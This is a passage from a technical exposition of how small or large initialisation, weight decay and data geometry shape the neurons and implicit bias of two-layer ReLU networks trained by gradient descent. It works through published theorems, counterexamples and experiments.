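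The (1, 2) group grows fastest, and it can fit both labels by itself. Once it has fitted them, y_i − f(x_i) is zero for both inputs and the other groups stop growing. At α = one millionth, the separation between groups is good but not perfect. When the (1, 2) group reaches length 1, a neuron along (0, 1) has a length of about 0.23. A neuron's effect on the output is proportional to the square of its length, so this neuron has about 5 per cent of the effect of a neuron of length 1.

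If no neuron with a positive output weight starts active on both inputs, the final network fits the data with two directions instead of one and has a higher norm. This happens in about 26 per cent of networks with ten neurons, but in only about 0.1 per cent of networks with 50. In these networks, the group along (0, 1) fits the second label at around time 14, and the loss drops from 1.25 to 0.25. The loss stays there until the group along (1, 0) has grown, at around time 28.

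*Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (Town, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) analysed this stepwise process for any number of mutually perpendicular inputs of length 1. The component of w_j along each such input changes separately. If the input's label and the neuron's output weight have opposite signs, the component falls to zero and the neuron switches off on that input. The starting weights therefore determine the direction each neuron turns toward.

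Town and colleagues trained six neurons on 64 inputs from a small initialisation. The loss stayed flat for long periods and then dropped suddenly each time the network fitted another set of inputs. The drops came at the times their algorithm had computed from the starting weights without training the network.

When the inputs are not perpendicular, a neuron can change its activation pattern as it turns, and D changes with it. The directions then follow a single function on the unit sphere,

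G(u) = u·D(u).

Neurons with positive output weights climb G and those with negative output weights descend it, until they reach a local maximum or minimum or become inactive on every input. Each activation pattern contributes at most one such resting direction. Many patterns contribute none because their D lies outside the directions that have that pattern. A neuron moving towards D then enters another pattern before reaching it.

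### From an observation to a general theorem

Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly (2018) introduced this account in *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features*. They noticed that when a network fits points on a line, the kinks in its output (the places where a neuron switches on or off) move and line up while the training loss stays about the same. They derived the equations for direction and length, and argued that as the starting weights and the step size go to zero, the learned function must be one of a finite set that depends only on the training data. For K points on a line, each of these functions has at most 2K + 1 kinks, however many neurons the network has.

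In one experiment, the training points came from a W-shaped function made of straight pieces. The network's kinks gathered at the bends of the W, so the number of distinct kinks depended on the target function, not on the number of training points.

A test on MNIST partly supported the theory. Maennel and colleagues imitated an infinitely small initialisation with an algorithm that starts by training one neuron and then adds others one at a time. With many training images, its test accuracy was close to that of ordinary gradient descent on the full network. With few images, the two accuracies clearly differed, so the idealised process does not capture everything that ordinary training does.

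A second line of research studied the same gathering of neurons under the name "condensation". In *On the dynamics of three-layer neural networks*, Chen and Luo (2024) trace it to a study by Luo, Xu and colleagues of how the initialisation affects wide networks. They credit Zhou and colleagues with a more detailed analysis of two-layer networks and extend it to three layers. *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (2025) lists other causes besides a small initialisation, such as dropout, a training method that switches off random neurons at each step.

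The argument by Maennel and colleagues is partly informal and concerns infinitely small starting weights. Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, proved a version for starting weights of finite size. It covers ReLU and leaky ReLU networks, with either the squared or the cross-entropy loss. They start each weight at a scale of λ/√m, where m is the number of neurons, and show that below some threshold for λ the alignment phase lasts for a time

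ε ln(1/λ)/D_max,

where D_max is the greatest length that D can have and ε is any constant below 1/3. By the end of the phase, each neuron has either aligned with a resting direction of G or become inactive on every input. Meanwhile, no output weight grows by more than a factor of λ^(−2ε). With λ at one millionth and ε at 0.3, that is a factor of about 4,000, which leaves the weights below 0.4 per cent of the size at which they would matter.

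The threshold for λ does not depend on the number of neurons, so the theorem applies to infinitely wide networks. The threshold depends on the data, and Boursier and Flammarion do not know in general how it changes with the number of examples or input dimensions. They also assume that G has no saddle points, because a neuron could stay near one indefinitely. The theorem excludes neurons that start almost exactly opposite their target direction, because they turn very slowly at first.

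The theorem does not determine how many directions remain. The general upper bound grows like n^d, which is far too large to explain simple solutions. In practice the number is usually small. Earlier studies that followed training from start to finish found one or two directions, and four for XOR. Boursier and Flammarion regard a general understanding of this number as an open problem.

Much less is known about deeper networks. Chou, Maly and Rauhut (2026), in *Compressive Sensing*, describe extensions to ReLU networks with more than two layers as "widely open". Kumar and Haupt proved that in deep homogeneous networks, the vector of all the weights converges in direction while it is still small, and that the smallest weights converge in direction again near certain later plateaus of the loss. They also observed in experiments, but did not prove, that only a few neurons per layer remain in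 use and that the weight matrices have rank one.

### What a larger initialisation changes

With large starting weights, the network's output is not close to zero, so the neurons affect one another from the first step. More importantly, the network can fit the data while every neuron stays close to its random starting direction, which researchers call lazy training. Suppose a network has 1,000 neurons with weight vectors of length 1 and output weights of ±1, and 500 of them are active on some input of length 1. Moving each active weight vector by 0.002 along that input, with the sign of its output weight, changes the network's output by 1 but turns no neuron by more than about 0.1 degrees. In this regime, the output is nearly a linear function of the changes in the weights.

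Luo, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Phase diagram for two-layer ReLU neural networks at infinite-width limit*, showed both extremes with 1,000 neurons and four points on a line. They drew the starting weights from a standard normal distribution and divided the network's output by a constant. Dividing the output is equivalent to shrinking the starting weights, apart from the speed of training.

With a divisor of about 32 (a standard deviation of 0.18), the neurons ended up close to where they began, and the learned curve was jagged. With a divisor of about 178,000 (a standard deviation of 0.0024), the neurons that contributed to the output gathered in a few directions, and the curve consisted of straight segments between the points.

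Maennel and colleagues isolated the effect of scale even better by multiplying the same random starting weights by different factors. The learned curve became simpler as the factor fell from 0.8 to 0.2, and its pieces looked straight at factors of 0.1 and below.

The width of the network also matters, since with more neurons, each one can change less to produce the same change in the output. Luo and colleagues classify initialisations by how the starting scale shrinks as the network gets wider. As the width goes to infinity, the hidden weights' movement relative to their starting size goes to zero in the linear regime, goes to infinity in the condensed regime, and stays finite on the boundary between the two. Xavier initialisation, a common choice in practice, lies on this boundary, so a network trained with ordinary settings may not behave as the small-initialisation theory predicts.

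### Clustering through weight decay

A network can start with large weights and still end up with clustered neurons if the training objective includes weight decay. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, trained 200 neurons on four points from a target made of two ReLU functions. They distinguish three stages:

1. **Fitting.** The training loss falls quickly while the neurons still point in many directions. The loss reached its minimum at epoch 447.
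2. **Compression.** Weight decay shrinks the neurons until their sizes level off, at around epoch 16,000. The directions begin to narrow but remain spread out.
3. **Condensation.** The neurons gather into tight groups although their sizes hardly change. By epoch 80,000 the learned function was close to the target, and the test loss had fallen long after the training loss.

Weight decay pulls each weight vector straight towards the origin, so it can turn a neuron only indirectly, through the training error. Without weight decay, the error would go to zero, D would vanish and the neurons would stop turning. Weight decay prevents a perfect fit, so a small error remains. As the weights shrink, this error grows, D gets longer, and the neurons turn towards the resting directions that the error creates.

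The objective here includes a penalty on the squared norm, so this is not implicit bias. The neurons also align after the network fits the data, whereas with a small initialisation they align before it does.

This theory is less complete than the theory of early alignment. Xu and colleagues prove that a group of neurons contracts if its members stay near a slowly moving resting direction and keep the same activation pattern. They do not show that these conditions follow from a random start, or that the final directions match the target's. In further experiments, the network had more directions than the target.

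### When too few directions remain

Early alignment can remove directions that the network needs, as Maennel and colleagues already noticed. Suppose each input is a point less than 1 from the origin, with an extra entry of 1 appended as a bias, and all the labels are positive. Then G has only one resting direction for neurons with positive output weights, and in the limit of infinitely small starting weights the network can do no more than a single neuron could. Maennel and colleagues expected a realistic small initialisation to avoid this, because some small weight vectors would still point elsewhere and could grow later.

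Boursier and Flammarion proved that this escape can fail at a finite initialisation scale, however many neurons the network has. Their theorem covers a range of datasets with three points, including the inputs (−0.9, 1), (0, 1) and (0.9, 1) with labels 1, 0.1 and 1. Two neurons are enough to fit these exactly. With z as the first entry of the input, one solution is

f = 1.056 [σ(z + 0.047) + σ(−z + 0.047)].

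Gradient flow from small weights does not find it. A neuron that is active on all three inputs has D = (0, 0.7), so it ends up along (0, 1). A neuron that is active only on the first input has D = (−0.3, 0.33), but a weight vector in that direction is active on all three inputs. The neuron therefore becomes active on the other inputs as it turns, and also ends up along (0, 1). So does every other neuron with a positive output weight, except those that start inactive on all three inputs, which never move. About 27 per cent of random directions are inactive on all three.

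The aligned neurons now act as one neuron that is active everywhere, so they can produce only a linear function of the inputs. They grow until they reach the least-squares fit, which for these points is a constant.

| z | Label | Output | Label minus output |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.7 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

At this point D is zero for every neuron that is active on all three inputs, because the errors cancel. Small differences in direction within the group do not affect this, because they do not change the activation pattern. A neuron along (1, 0) with a positive output weight would reduce the loss by raising the output only at the right-hand point, but no such neuron is left.

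Neurons with negative output weights cannot reduce the loss either. To do so, one would have to lower the output more at the middle point than it does on average at the two ends. But a ReLU neuron's activation is convex in z, so its value in the middle is never above the average of its values at the ends. Training stalls at a loss of 0.09, down from 0.335 at the start.

Adding neurons doesn't solve the problem, because the initialisation threshold in the theorem depends only on the data. Boursier and Flammarion explain why this doesn't contradict earlier proofs that infinitely wide networks reach a perfect fit. Those proofs require the neurons to cover every direction throughout training, which they guarantee by assuming either a smooth activation function or infinitely many training examples. Neither assumption holds for a ReLU network trained on three examples.

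The theorem requires each output weight to start at least as large as the length of its neuron's weight vector, so that no output weight can change sign. Without this condition, some output weights change sign in the three-point example, and the network fits the data perfectly. With leaky ReLU, neurons on the inactive side still move, some very slowly, so a wide enough network keeps the directions it needs to fit these points. Boursier and Flammarion expect both kinds of network to fail on other data. In one of their experiments on a larger dataset, training ended with the equivalent of five neurons when the data required eight. They leave open whether classification training can stall in the same way.

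Small initial weights give simpler solutions but can prevent the network from fitting its training data, while large ones make fitting easy but leave the neurons near their random initial directions. Boursier and Flammarion suggest that an intermediate scale may work best in practice, although it is harder to analyse than either extreme. They also suspect that a stalled network may still predict well on new data, since the one in the three-point example found the best fit possible with a single neuron.

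## Which norm gradient descent reaches in regression

With the squared loss, training ends at weights of finite size. The gradient is zero at every exact fit, so the weights stop at the first one they reach, and the whole training path determines which one that is.

A linear model with one training example shows why the starting weights have a lasting effect in regression but not in classification. Let the input be (1, 0), the label 1 and the starting weight vector (0, 3). Every update is a multiple of (1, 0), so the second weight stays at 3. Under the squared loss, the first weight converges to 1 and training ends at (1, 3), although (1, 0) fits equally well with a much lower norm. Under the cross-entropy loss, the first weight instead grows without limit, as in margin maximisation, and the 3 becomes negligible beside it.

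If a linear model's weight vector w starts at zero, gradient descent keeps it a weighted sum of the training inputs, and the only exact fit of that form is the one with the lowest norm. A ReLU complicates this because the set of inputs that update a neuron changes during training.

### One neuron is enough to break the rule

Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, studied a single ReLU neuron, f(x) = σ(w·x), trained by gradient flow from w = 0. They take the slope of the ReLU at zero to be positive, since otherwise the weights would never change. Their training inputs are (3, −1, 0), (4, 2, 0) and (0, γ, γ), with labels 16, 18 and 0. Fitting the first two labels requires w = (5, −1, s), where s can be any number. For any s ≤ 0 the output on the third input is zero, matching its label. The exact fit with the lowest norm therefore has s =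 0, but gradient flow reaches it only if γ is zero.

| γ | Final value of s |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | between −0.045 and −0.035 |
| 2 | between −0.12 and −0.10 |
| 5 | between −0.22 and −0.20 |

This happens because the neuron is temporarily active on the third input. At first w moves in the direction (120, 20, 0), so its second entry rises and the neuron becomes active on the third input. Because that input has label 0, training then pushes w in the direction −(0, γ, γ), which makes the third entry negative. Later the second entry falls towards −1 and the neuron becomes inactive on that input. The other two inputs have a zero in the third place, so no later update can bring s back to zero.

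Suppose some function R(w) described the implicit bias, meaning that whenever gradient flow reaches an exact fit, that fit has the smallest R of all exact fits. The points (5, −1, s) with s ≤ 0 are exact fits for every γ, yet gradient flow ends at a different one for each γ in the table. Each of these end points must have the smallest R on that half-line, so R is equal at all of them. Rotating the inputs rotates the end points, and scaling the labels scales them, which extends the argument to every direction and length. Vardi and Shamir prove in this way that R must be constant everywhere except possibly at the origin, so R cannot determine which nonzero fit gradient flow reaches.

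The theorem rules out any formula in the weights alone, whether it measures norm, sparsity or something else, that is exact for every dataset. Rules that depend on the training data, rules that are exact on a restricted class of datasets, and approximate rules are still possible. Vardi and Shamir prove an approximate rule: if gradient flow from zero reaches an exact fit, its norm is at most twice the minimum. The proof takes any exact fit w* and shows that the distance from w to w* never increases. That distance starts at ‖w*‖, so w ends at most 2‖w*‖ from the origin. In the counterexample, the norm is less than 0.1 per cent above the minimum even at γ = 5.

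Leaky ReLU doesn't have this problem in the one-neuron case. Its slope is never zero, so each label determines w·x exactly and every input keeps contributing updates, as in a linear model. If gradient flow from zero reaches an exact fit, that fit therefore has the lowest norm.

Vardi and Shamir also trained a neuron together with its output weight, f(x) = a σ(w·x). Here gradient flow from near zero does balance |a| against the length of w. They argue, partly from numerical experiments, that no function of the weights can describe any preference beyond this balance. A rule for two-layer networks of any width would have to hold for this one-neuron case too, so the result limits what one can hope to prove in general.

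Lee, Sim and Ye (2022), in *Support Vectors and Gradient Dynamics of Single-Neuron ReLU Networks*, consider a rule that depends on the data. They describe the end point of training by the inputs on which the neuron is still active. If those inputs span the whole space, the final w is their least-squares fit. The fit that training selects therefore depends on which inputs the neuron drops, and determining those still requires following the training path.

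### Perpendicular inputs and the price of separate neurons

The path is much simpler when the training inputs are mutually perpendicular, because an update from one input doesn't change a neuron's response to the others. Suppose both layers are trained on the earlier two-input example, with labels 1 for (1, 0) and 2 for (0, 1). In a balanced network, half the squared norm is the sum of |a_j|‖w_j‖. A single neuron that fits both labels has a_j w_j = (1, 2), so the sum is √(1² + 2²) = √5, or about 2.24. If two neurons fit one label each, their products are (1, 0) and (0, 2), and the sum is 1 + 2 = 3.

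Sharing a direction gives a lower norm for the same reason that the diagonal of a rectangle is shorter than two adjacent sides combined. For any number of perpendicular inputs of length 1, the norm is lowest when one direction fits all the positive labels and another fits all the negative ones. Each direction adds the square root of the sum of its squared labels to the norm.

Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2022), in *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss*, proved that gradient flow approaches this minimum as the initialisation scale goes to zero. During early alignment, the neurons active on all the positively labelled inputs turn towards a shared direction for those labels, and the neurons active on all the negatively labelled inputs turn towards another. One group then grows and fits its labels, after which the loss stays almost constant until the other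 group has grown too.

An experiment with 60 neurons and two points on a line illustrates this. The points are z = −0.5 with label −1 and z = 2 with label 1, and appending an entry of 1 for the bias makes the two inputs perpendicular. The loss began to fall after about 5,000 steps, levelled off, and fell again at around step 11,000. A straight line fits both points, but the function with the lowest norm follows that line only between them and has half its slope on either side. Its norm is about 1.34, against about 2 for the full line, so the function that looks simplest need not have the lowest norm.

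The theorem requires at least one neuron that has a positive output weight and is active at initialisation on every positively labelled input, and at least one that has a negative output weight and is active on every negatively labelled input. If there are k positive labels, a random neuron meets the first requirement with probability 1/2^(k+1), which is 1 in 2,048 for k = 10 and about 1 in 8.6 billion for k = 32. The necessary width therefore grows exponentially with the number of examples. The proof also requires an initialisation scale that shrinks exponentially.

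Fitting the data takes far fewer neurons. In *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data*, Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach (2025) prove that 4 log(n/ε) neurons are enough for the loss to reach zero with probability at least 1 − ε. For 64 inputs and a 1 per cent failure probability, that is 36 neurons. Each input needs only one neuron that starts active on it and has an output weight of the right sign. A random neuron meets both conditions with probability 1/4, so the chance that none of the m neurons does so for a given input is (3/4)^m.

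The result holds at any initialisation scale, provided that no output weight starts smaller than the length of its neuron's weight vector. The inputs need only be nearly perpendicular, which random inputs usually are if their dimension is at least of order n². Nearly perpendicular inputs prevent the failure in the three-point example, where early alignment left too few directions to fit the labels. But the theorem doesn't determine the norm of the fit.

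In *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization*, Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues (2025) showed that such networks usually miss the exact minimum. When the inputs are perpendicular, a neuron that starts inactive on an input stays inactive on it. If no neuron starts active on all the inputs with the same label sign, none can become the shared neuron that the minimum requires. The probability of missing the minimum is at least 1 − m/2^k, where m is the number of neurons and k is the number of positive or negative labels, whichever is larger. With a million neurons and 32 labels of each sign, this probability exceeds 99.97 per cent.

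Their theorem covers gradient flow with weight decay, from both large and small initialisations, so even an explicit penalty on the norm doesn't lead training to the minimum. The difficulty also arises when inputs aren't perpendicular. In experiments with Gaussian inputs, few combinations of activation patterns allowed the lowest regularised loss until the width approached the number of patterns a neuron could have.

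### One neuron at a time

Missing the exact minimum matters little if the norm is still close to it. Town and colleagues settled this for perpendicular inputs by working out what happens at each plateau of the loss. They consider the limit of a vanishing initialisation scale, where the process repeats three steps:

1. Each neuron that is still tiny aligns with the unfitted inputs on which it is active and whose labels match its output sign. It grows faster if there are more of these inputs or if their labels are larger.
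2. The first neuron to reach a substantial length fits all of those inputs and stops growing. This takes so little time compared with the plateau that the loss appears to drop at once.
3. The fitted inputs no longer affect the remaining neurons. Any neuron that shared them turns to a new direction and grows more slowly, but it keeps the length it has already gained.

The process ends when no remaining neuron can fit another input. If one neuron covers all the positive labels and another covers all the negative ones, the process has two steps and reproduces the 2022 result.

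In Town and colleagues' run with six neurons and 64 inputs, the loss dropped at the predicted times, but all the labels and output weights were positive. The weights started at e^−500, or about 10^−217, and the first drop came after roughly 507,000 epochs. Starting this small separates the drops cleanly but is far from ordinary practice. Six neurons are also close to the minimum needed to fit the data. Each input has a 1 in 64 chance that no neuron starts active on it, so only about 36 per cent of random starts have an active neuron for every input. This run's start did, and training brought the loss below 10^−20.

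The norm stays low because each new neuron fits many inputs together. A random neuron is active on about half of the inputs that remain, so a rough picture of the process is repeated halving. For 64 inputs that all have label 1, the costs would be:

| How the neurons divide the inputs | Half the squared norm |
|---|---|
| One neuron fits all 64 | 8 |
| Neurons fit 32, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1 | 17.9 |
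| One neuron fits each input | 64 |

With more inputs, the cost of halving approaches 2.41 times the minimum, and both grow like √n. One neuron per input would cost n. Town and colleagues prove a bound of this kind without assuming exact halving. With high probability, half the squared norm is at most

5 (√n₊ + √n₋) × the largest |y_i|,

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative labels. This is within a constant factor of the minimum if the labels have similar sizes. A few very large labels among many small ones would make the bound much looser. The proof also limits how fast the width can grow with n, and the bound doesn't improve as neurons are added, although one would expect the norm to fall when more neurons can share inputs.

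In their experiments with 32 inputs and a tiny initialisation, the squared norm fell towards the theoretical minimum as the network became wider. With the default initialisation of the software library PyTorch, the squared norm increased with width. Extra neurons therefore lower the norm only if the initialisation is small enough for training to use them.

### Nearly perpendicular inputs

Random inputs in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, from March 2026, analyses this case for one or two neurons. Gradient descent takes finite steps and changes only the hidden weights. With two neurons, one has output weight +1 and the other −1. At the start, both have small hidden weights and are active on every example.

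After the first step, the positive neuron is active only on the positively labelled examples and the negative neuron only on the rest. These two sets never change afterwards, so training each neuron amounts to ordinary linear regression on its own examples. The distance between the result and the lowest-norm fit is of order √(n/‖λ‖₁), where ‖λ‖₁ is the total variance of the input's entries. For d entries of variance 1, the distance is of order √(n/d).

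The gap has the same cause as in Vardi and Shamir's counterexample. The first step pushes the positive neuron's output below zero on the negatively labelled examples. The neuron then switches off on them, so no later update removes the part of w that the step added. The bound for each neuron therefore depends on the number of examples with the opposite label. A single positive neuron with only positive labels reaches the lowest norm exactly.

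The distance goes to zero as d grows, but so does the norm of the fit. If the labels are ±1, fitting n₊ nearly perpendicular inputs of length √d takes a weight vector of length about √(n₊/d), and the distance for the same neuron is of order √(n₋/d). With equal numbers of positive and negative labels, the two shrink at the same rate, so the solution does not get closer to the lowest-norm fit relative to the size of that fit. The analysis also requires d to be at least of order n², and it covers wider networks only from special starting points where different groups of neurons are active on different examples.

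### Fewer directions at a higher norm

When the inputs are not perpendicular, a small initialisation can favour few directions over a low norm. Boursier and colleagues (2025) prove this for a family of datasets with as many examples as dimensions, whose labels come from a linear teacher. The inputs lie close enough together that all the growing neurons align, and the final network is equivalent to a single neuron. It fits the labels almost exactly, with a small error due to weight decay. A network with two directions could achieve a lower regularised loss, because using a neuron that is inactive on some of the inputs allows it to produce the same labels with a lower weight norm. The result holds for any width of at least two, if the initialisation and the weight decay are both small enough.

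They also trained 100 neurons on five-dimensional data of this kind. With a small initialisation, the effective number of dimensions that the hidden weights occupied dropped within 1,000 epochs. With a large one, it stayed at five until about 10 million epochs, long after the network had fitted the data. The small initialisation gave fewer directions but a higher final norm, so which network is simpler depends on the measure used.

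### Stopping short of an exact fit

With enough training examples, a small initialisation can prevent the network from fitting them all, which can improve its predictions. In *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Boursier and Flammarion (2024) studied labels from a linear teacher with added random noise, which an exact fit would have to reproduce.

There can be no more perpendicular inputs than dimensions, and with such inputs neurons can settle in a different direction for every activation pattern. When examples far outnumber dimensions, the vector D that steers each neuron during early alignment is an average over many examples, so the noise mostly cancels. Under the theorem's assumptions, neurons can then settle in only two directions, one close to the teacher's and one nearly opposite. Neurons with positive output weights gather around the first, and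 those with negative output weights gather around the second. Each group then acts as one neuron and grows until it reaches the least-squares fit to the examples on its side. The resulting function is nearly linear and does not fit most of the noisy labels.

Boursier and Flammarion prove that this happens, with high probability, once n exceeds a threshold of order d³ log d, however wide the network is. The proof assumes that no input is nearly perpendicular to the teacher's direction, and that each output weight starts at least twice as large as the length of its neuron's weight vector. Their main experiment drops both assumptions and uses 10,000 neurons with five-dimensional Gaussian inputs, for a total of 60,000 weights.

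With 500 examples, the network fitted every label, and 69 per cent of its neurons were more than about 26 degrees away from the least-squares line. At around 3,000 examples, the network switched from fitting every label to learning a nearly linear function, although it still had 20 weights per example. With 5,000 examples, 91 per cent of the neurons were within 26 degrees of that line, and the test loss was close to the noise level, much lower than for networks that fitted every label. It was still slightly higher than that of least squares because a few neurons remained unaligned and fitted some individual points.

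The benefit depends on the target. Least squares is a good solution here because the teacher is linear and the labels are noisy. In the three-point example, however, the network stalled on labels it could have fitted with two neurons. In additional experiments with a more complex teacher, with a smoother activation function and with the Adam optimiser, the networks also learned functions that predicted well without fitting every label.

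Early alignment may not be the only cause of such failures. Boursier and Flammarion cite Qiao and colleagues, who argue that finite step sizes make exact fits unstable when there are many one-dimensional examples. But this instability cannot explain why training in Boursier and Flammarion's own setting still missed the noisy labels at very small step sizes. They leave open which mechanism is responsible when larger models, such as image generators, also stop short of fitting their training data.

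## Linear teachers and ReLU students

A linear teacher is a single vector w*. In regression it labels an input x with w*·x, and in classification with the sign of w*·x, so the correct boundary between the classes is a plane through the origin. A student with many neurons can reach zero training error on a finite set of these labels with either a flat boundary or a folded one.

Sarussi and colleagues asked which boundary training finds. Their student has 2k leaky ReLU neurons:

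f(x) = v [σ(w_1·x) + … + σ(w_k·x)] − v [σ(u_1·x) + … + σ(u_k·x)].

The output weights v and −v stay fixed, so training changes only the positive neurons w_j and the negative neurons u_j. SGD minimises the cross-entropy loss one example at a time, and each epoch goes through all n examples once. Every example satisfies y w*·x ≥ 1, so no input lies on the teacher's boundary.

### Fitting the labels

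Sarussi and colleagues proved that SGD fits the training data without getting stuck, even though the loss is not convex in the weights. For any ε, the average training loss falls below ε within O(n⁴/ε²) updates. This holds for every width, step size and initialisation scale, although the constant depends on all three and on the slope α of the leaky ReLU.

The proof compares the current weights with those of a reference network in which every positive neuron equals w* and every negative neuron equals −w*. Every update increases their inner product, and an update on an example whose loss exceeds ε₀ increases it by at least a fixed amount. The squared norm of the current weights grows by at most a fixed amount per update, so the norm grows no faster than the square root of the number of updates. The inner product cannot exceed the product of the two norms. If every epoch contained an example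 with a loss above ε₀, the inner product would grow linearly and eventually exceed this limit. Such epochs must therefore stop after at most about n²/ε₀² updates.

The loss on an example can rise again later in the same epoch, by an amount proportional to nε₀. Keeping the final loss below ε therefore requires ε₀ to be about ε/n, which turns n²/ε₀² into n⁴/ε². The leaky slope is essential because it makes every example move every neuron, while a plain ReLU neuron would not move on an example where it is inactive.

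The bound is more useful as a guarantee that training eventually succeeds than as an estimate of how long it takes, since n⁴/ε² is already a trillion for 100 examples and a loss of 0.01. It applies equally to the two initialisation scales in their experiment with 100 neurons in the plane, so the ability to fit the labels cannot explain why the results differed. At a standard deviation of 0.001, the boundary was almost straight, and the positive and negative neurons each formed one tight cluster. At 30, the boundary was bent and there were no clusters.

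### From clusters to a straight boundary

Two perfect clusters always give a straight boundary in a leaky ReLU network. If every positive neuron equals w and every negative neuron equals u, the output is

f(x) = kv [σ(w·x) − σ(u·x)].

Leaky ReLU is strictly increasing, so this is positive exactly when w·x > u·x, and the boundary is the plane (w − u)·x = 0.

The output itself need not be linear. With w = (1, 0) and u = (0, 1), the inputs (2, 1) and (−1, −2) lie on the same side of the boundary and at the same distance from it. The difference σ(w·x) − σ(u·x) is 1 for the first input and only α for the second.

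The argument fails for plain ReLU, which is zero for all negative inputs. With the same two vectors, both neurons are inactive when both entries of x are negative, so the output is zero. If zero counts as a positive prediction, the boundary runs down the diagonal to the origin and then turns 45 degrees to follow the horizontal axis. The boundary follows the vertical axis instead if zero counts as negative. The problem disappears if the two clusters point in exactly opposite directions, because every input off the boundary then activates the neurons in one cluster.

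Real clusters have some width. Let w̄ and ū be the averages of the positive and negative neurons, and let r be the largest distance from any neuron to its group's average. Sarussi and colleagues proved that the network makes the same prediction as the linear classifier with weight vector w̄ − ū on every input with

|(w̄ − ū)·x| ≥ 2r‖x‖.

Their proof goes through several cases, but a shorter argument also works. Each w_j·x differs from w̄·x by at most r‖x‖, and so does each u_j·x from ū·x. If (w̄ − ū)·x is at least 2r‖x‖, then w_j·x is at least as large as u_i·x for every pair of a positive and a negative neuron. Because σ is increasing, the positive neurons together contribute at least as much as the negative ones. They contribute strictly more unless all these values are equal. That cannot happen for a nonzero difference, because the neurons of a group cannot all lie on the same side of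 their average.

The boundary can therefore bend only inside a band around the plane (w̄ − ū)·x = 0. An input is outside the band if the cosine of its angle to w̄ − ū is at least 2r/‖w̄ − ū‖ in absolute value. (Sarussi and colleagues omit the factor 2 when they restate this condition in terms of the angle.) For example, if ‖w̄ − ū‖ = 2 and r = 0.05, the threshold is 0.05, and the band extends about 2.9 degrees on either side of the plane.

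Whether 2.9 degrees is narrow depends on the number of dimensions. If inputs in d dimensions are equally likely to point in any direction, their cosine with a fixed vector is typically about 1/√d in size. Only 3 per cent of such inputs would fall inside the band in the plane, compared with 27 per cent in 50 dimensions and 84 per cent in 784 dimensions, the number of pixels in an MNIST image. In high dimensions, the clusters must therefore be much tighter for the theorem to cover most inputs.

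Separable classes tend to lie away from the boundary, so this calculation may be too pessimistic for real data. Sarussi and colleagues measured the share of points inside the band for Gaussian data and for pairs of MNIST digits such as 0 and 1 or 3 and 5, recomputing r and the band after every epoch. The share of training and test points inside the band fell to zero with a small initialisation, so the network classified all of them exactly as a linear classifier would. It did not fall to zero with a large initialisation. They also found that both r/‖w̄ − ū‖ and the largest angle between neurons of the same group shrank towards zero during training.

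### When the neurons agree

Under the KKT conditions, neurons with the same output weight and the same activation pattern are identical. Sarussi and colleagues turn this into a condition on training, which they call a neural agreement regime. In this regime, all positive neurons respond to any given training input with the same sign, and so do all negative neurons, although the two groups may differ from each other. In addition, when each weight vector is rescaled to length 1, its product with every training input must be at least some β > 0 in absolute value.

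If gradient flow enters an agreement regime once the loss is low and never leaves it, the normalised network converges to two perfect clusters, and its decision boundary is straight. The neurons can be far apart when the flow enters the regime. For example, if the training inputs are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), all vectors with a clearly positive first entry agree, including some that are more than 150 degrees apart.

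In the special case of perfect agreement, every positive neuron classifies all the training data correctly and every negative neuron gets all of it wrong. The slope of each neuron on each input is then known in advance. A positive neuron has slope 1 on positive examples and α on negative ones, and a negative neuron has the reverse. Margin maximisation reduces to a convex problem with only two unknown vectors:

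minimise ‖w‖² + ‖u‖², subject to

- w·x − α u·x ≥ 1 for every positive example;
- u·x − α w·x ≥ 1 for every negative example.

This problem has a single solution, so here a KKT point cannot be a poor local solution. If the data are symmetric, so that the training set contains (−x, −y) for every example (x, y), then replacing w by −u and u by −w leaves the problem unchanged. The single solution must therefore have u = −w. Both constraints become (1 + α) w·x ≥ 1 for the positive examples, and w is the lowest-norm linear classifier divided by 1 + α.

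Without symmetry, a straight boundary may not be the maximum-margin one. Take the positive examples (1, 1) and (1, −1) and the negative examples (−2, −2) and (−1, 1). For α close to zero, the solution is approximately w = (1, 0) and u = (−0.75, 0.25), so w − u = (1.75, −0.25). The maximum-margin linear classifier points along (1, 0), about 8 degrees away. The network has two clusters and a straight boundary, but the boundary differs from the maximum-margin one because the norm being minimised counts the two groups of neurons separately.

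Sarussi and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions for perfect agreement are demanding. First, gradient flow must already have entered some agreement regime permanently. Second, the smoothed margin must at some point exceed √k αv times the length of the longest input, which rules out solutions that rely on the leaky side of the neurons. For symmetric data, this is possible only if the input closest to the best linear boundary is farther from it than √2 α/(1 + α) times the length of the longest input, which is 13 per cent of that length for α = 0.1 and 1.4 per cent for α = 0.01. Third, no direction may classify all examples of one class correctly with margin β while also placing an example of the other class on the same side by that margin. Symmetric data always meet this third condition.

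Experiments with two Gaussian classes on opposite sides of the origin agreed with the theory. In the plane, the trained neurons and the boundary matched the solution of the convex problem. In 50 dimensions, with 400 examples and 100 neurons, the network also reached perfect agreement. With a single outlying positive point added to such data, the neurons in each group still came to agree with one another and the network still classified everything correctly, but some positive neurons never classified all the data correctly by themselves. Agreement is therefore more common than perfect agreement, but the theorem assumes agreement and does not derive it from the starting weights.

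### Why every neuron feels the same pull

For a linear teacher, one can calculate how the first phase of training produces clusters. While the network's output is close to zero, a neuron with a positive output weight turns towards D, the average of y x over all inputs, counting only those on which it is active. Let the inputs be Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction, and let the student use plain ReLU and the squared loss. With unlimited data,

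D(w) = E[(w*·x) x, counted only where w·x > 0].

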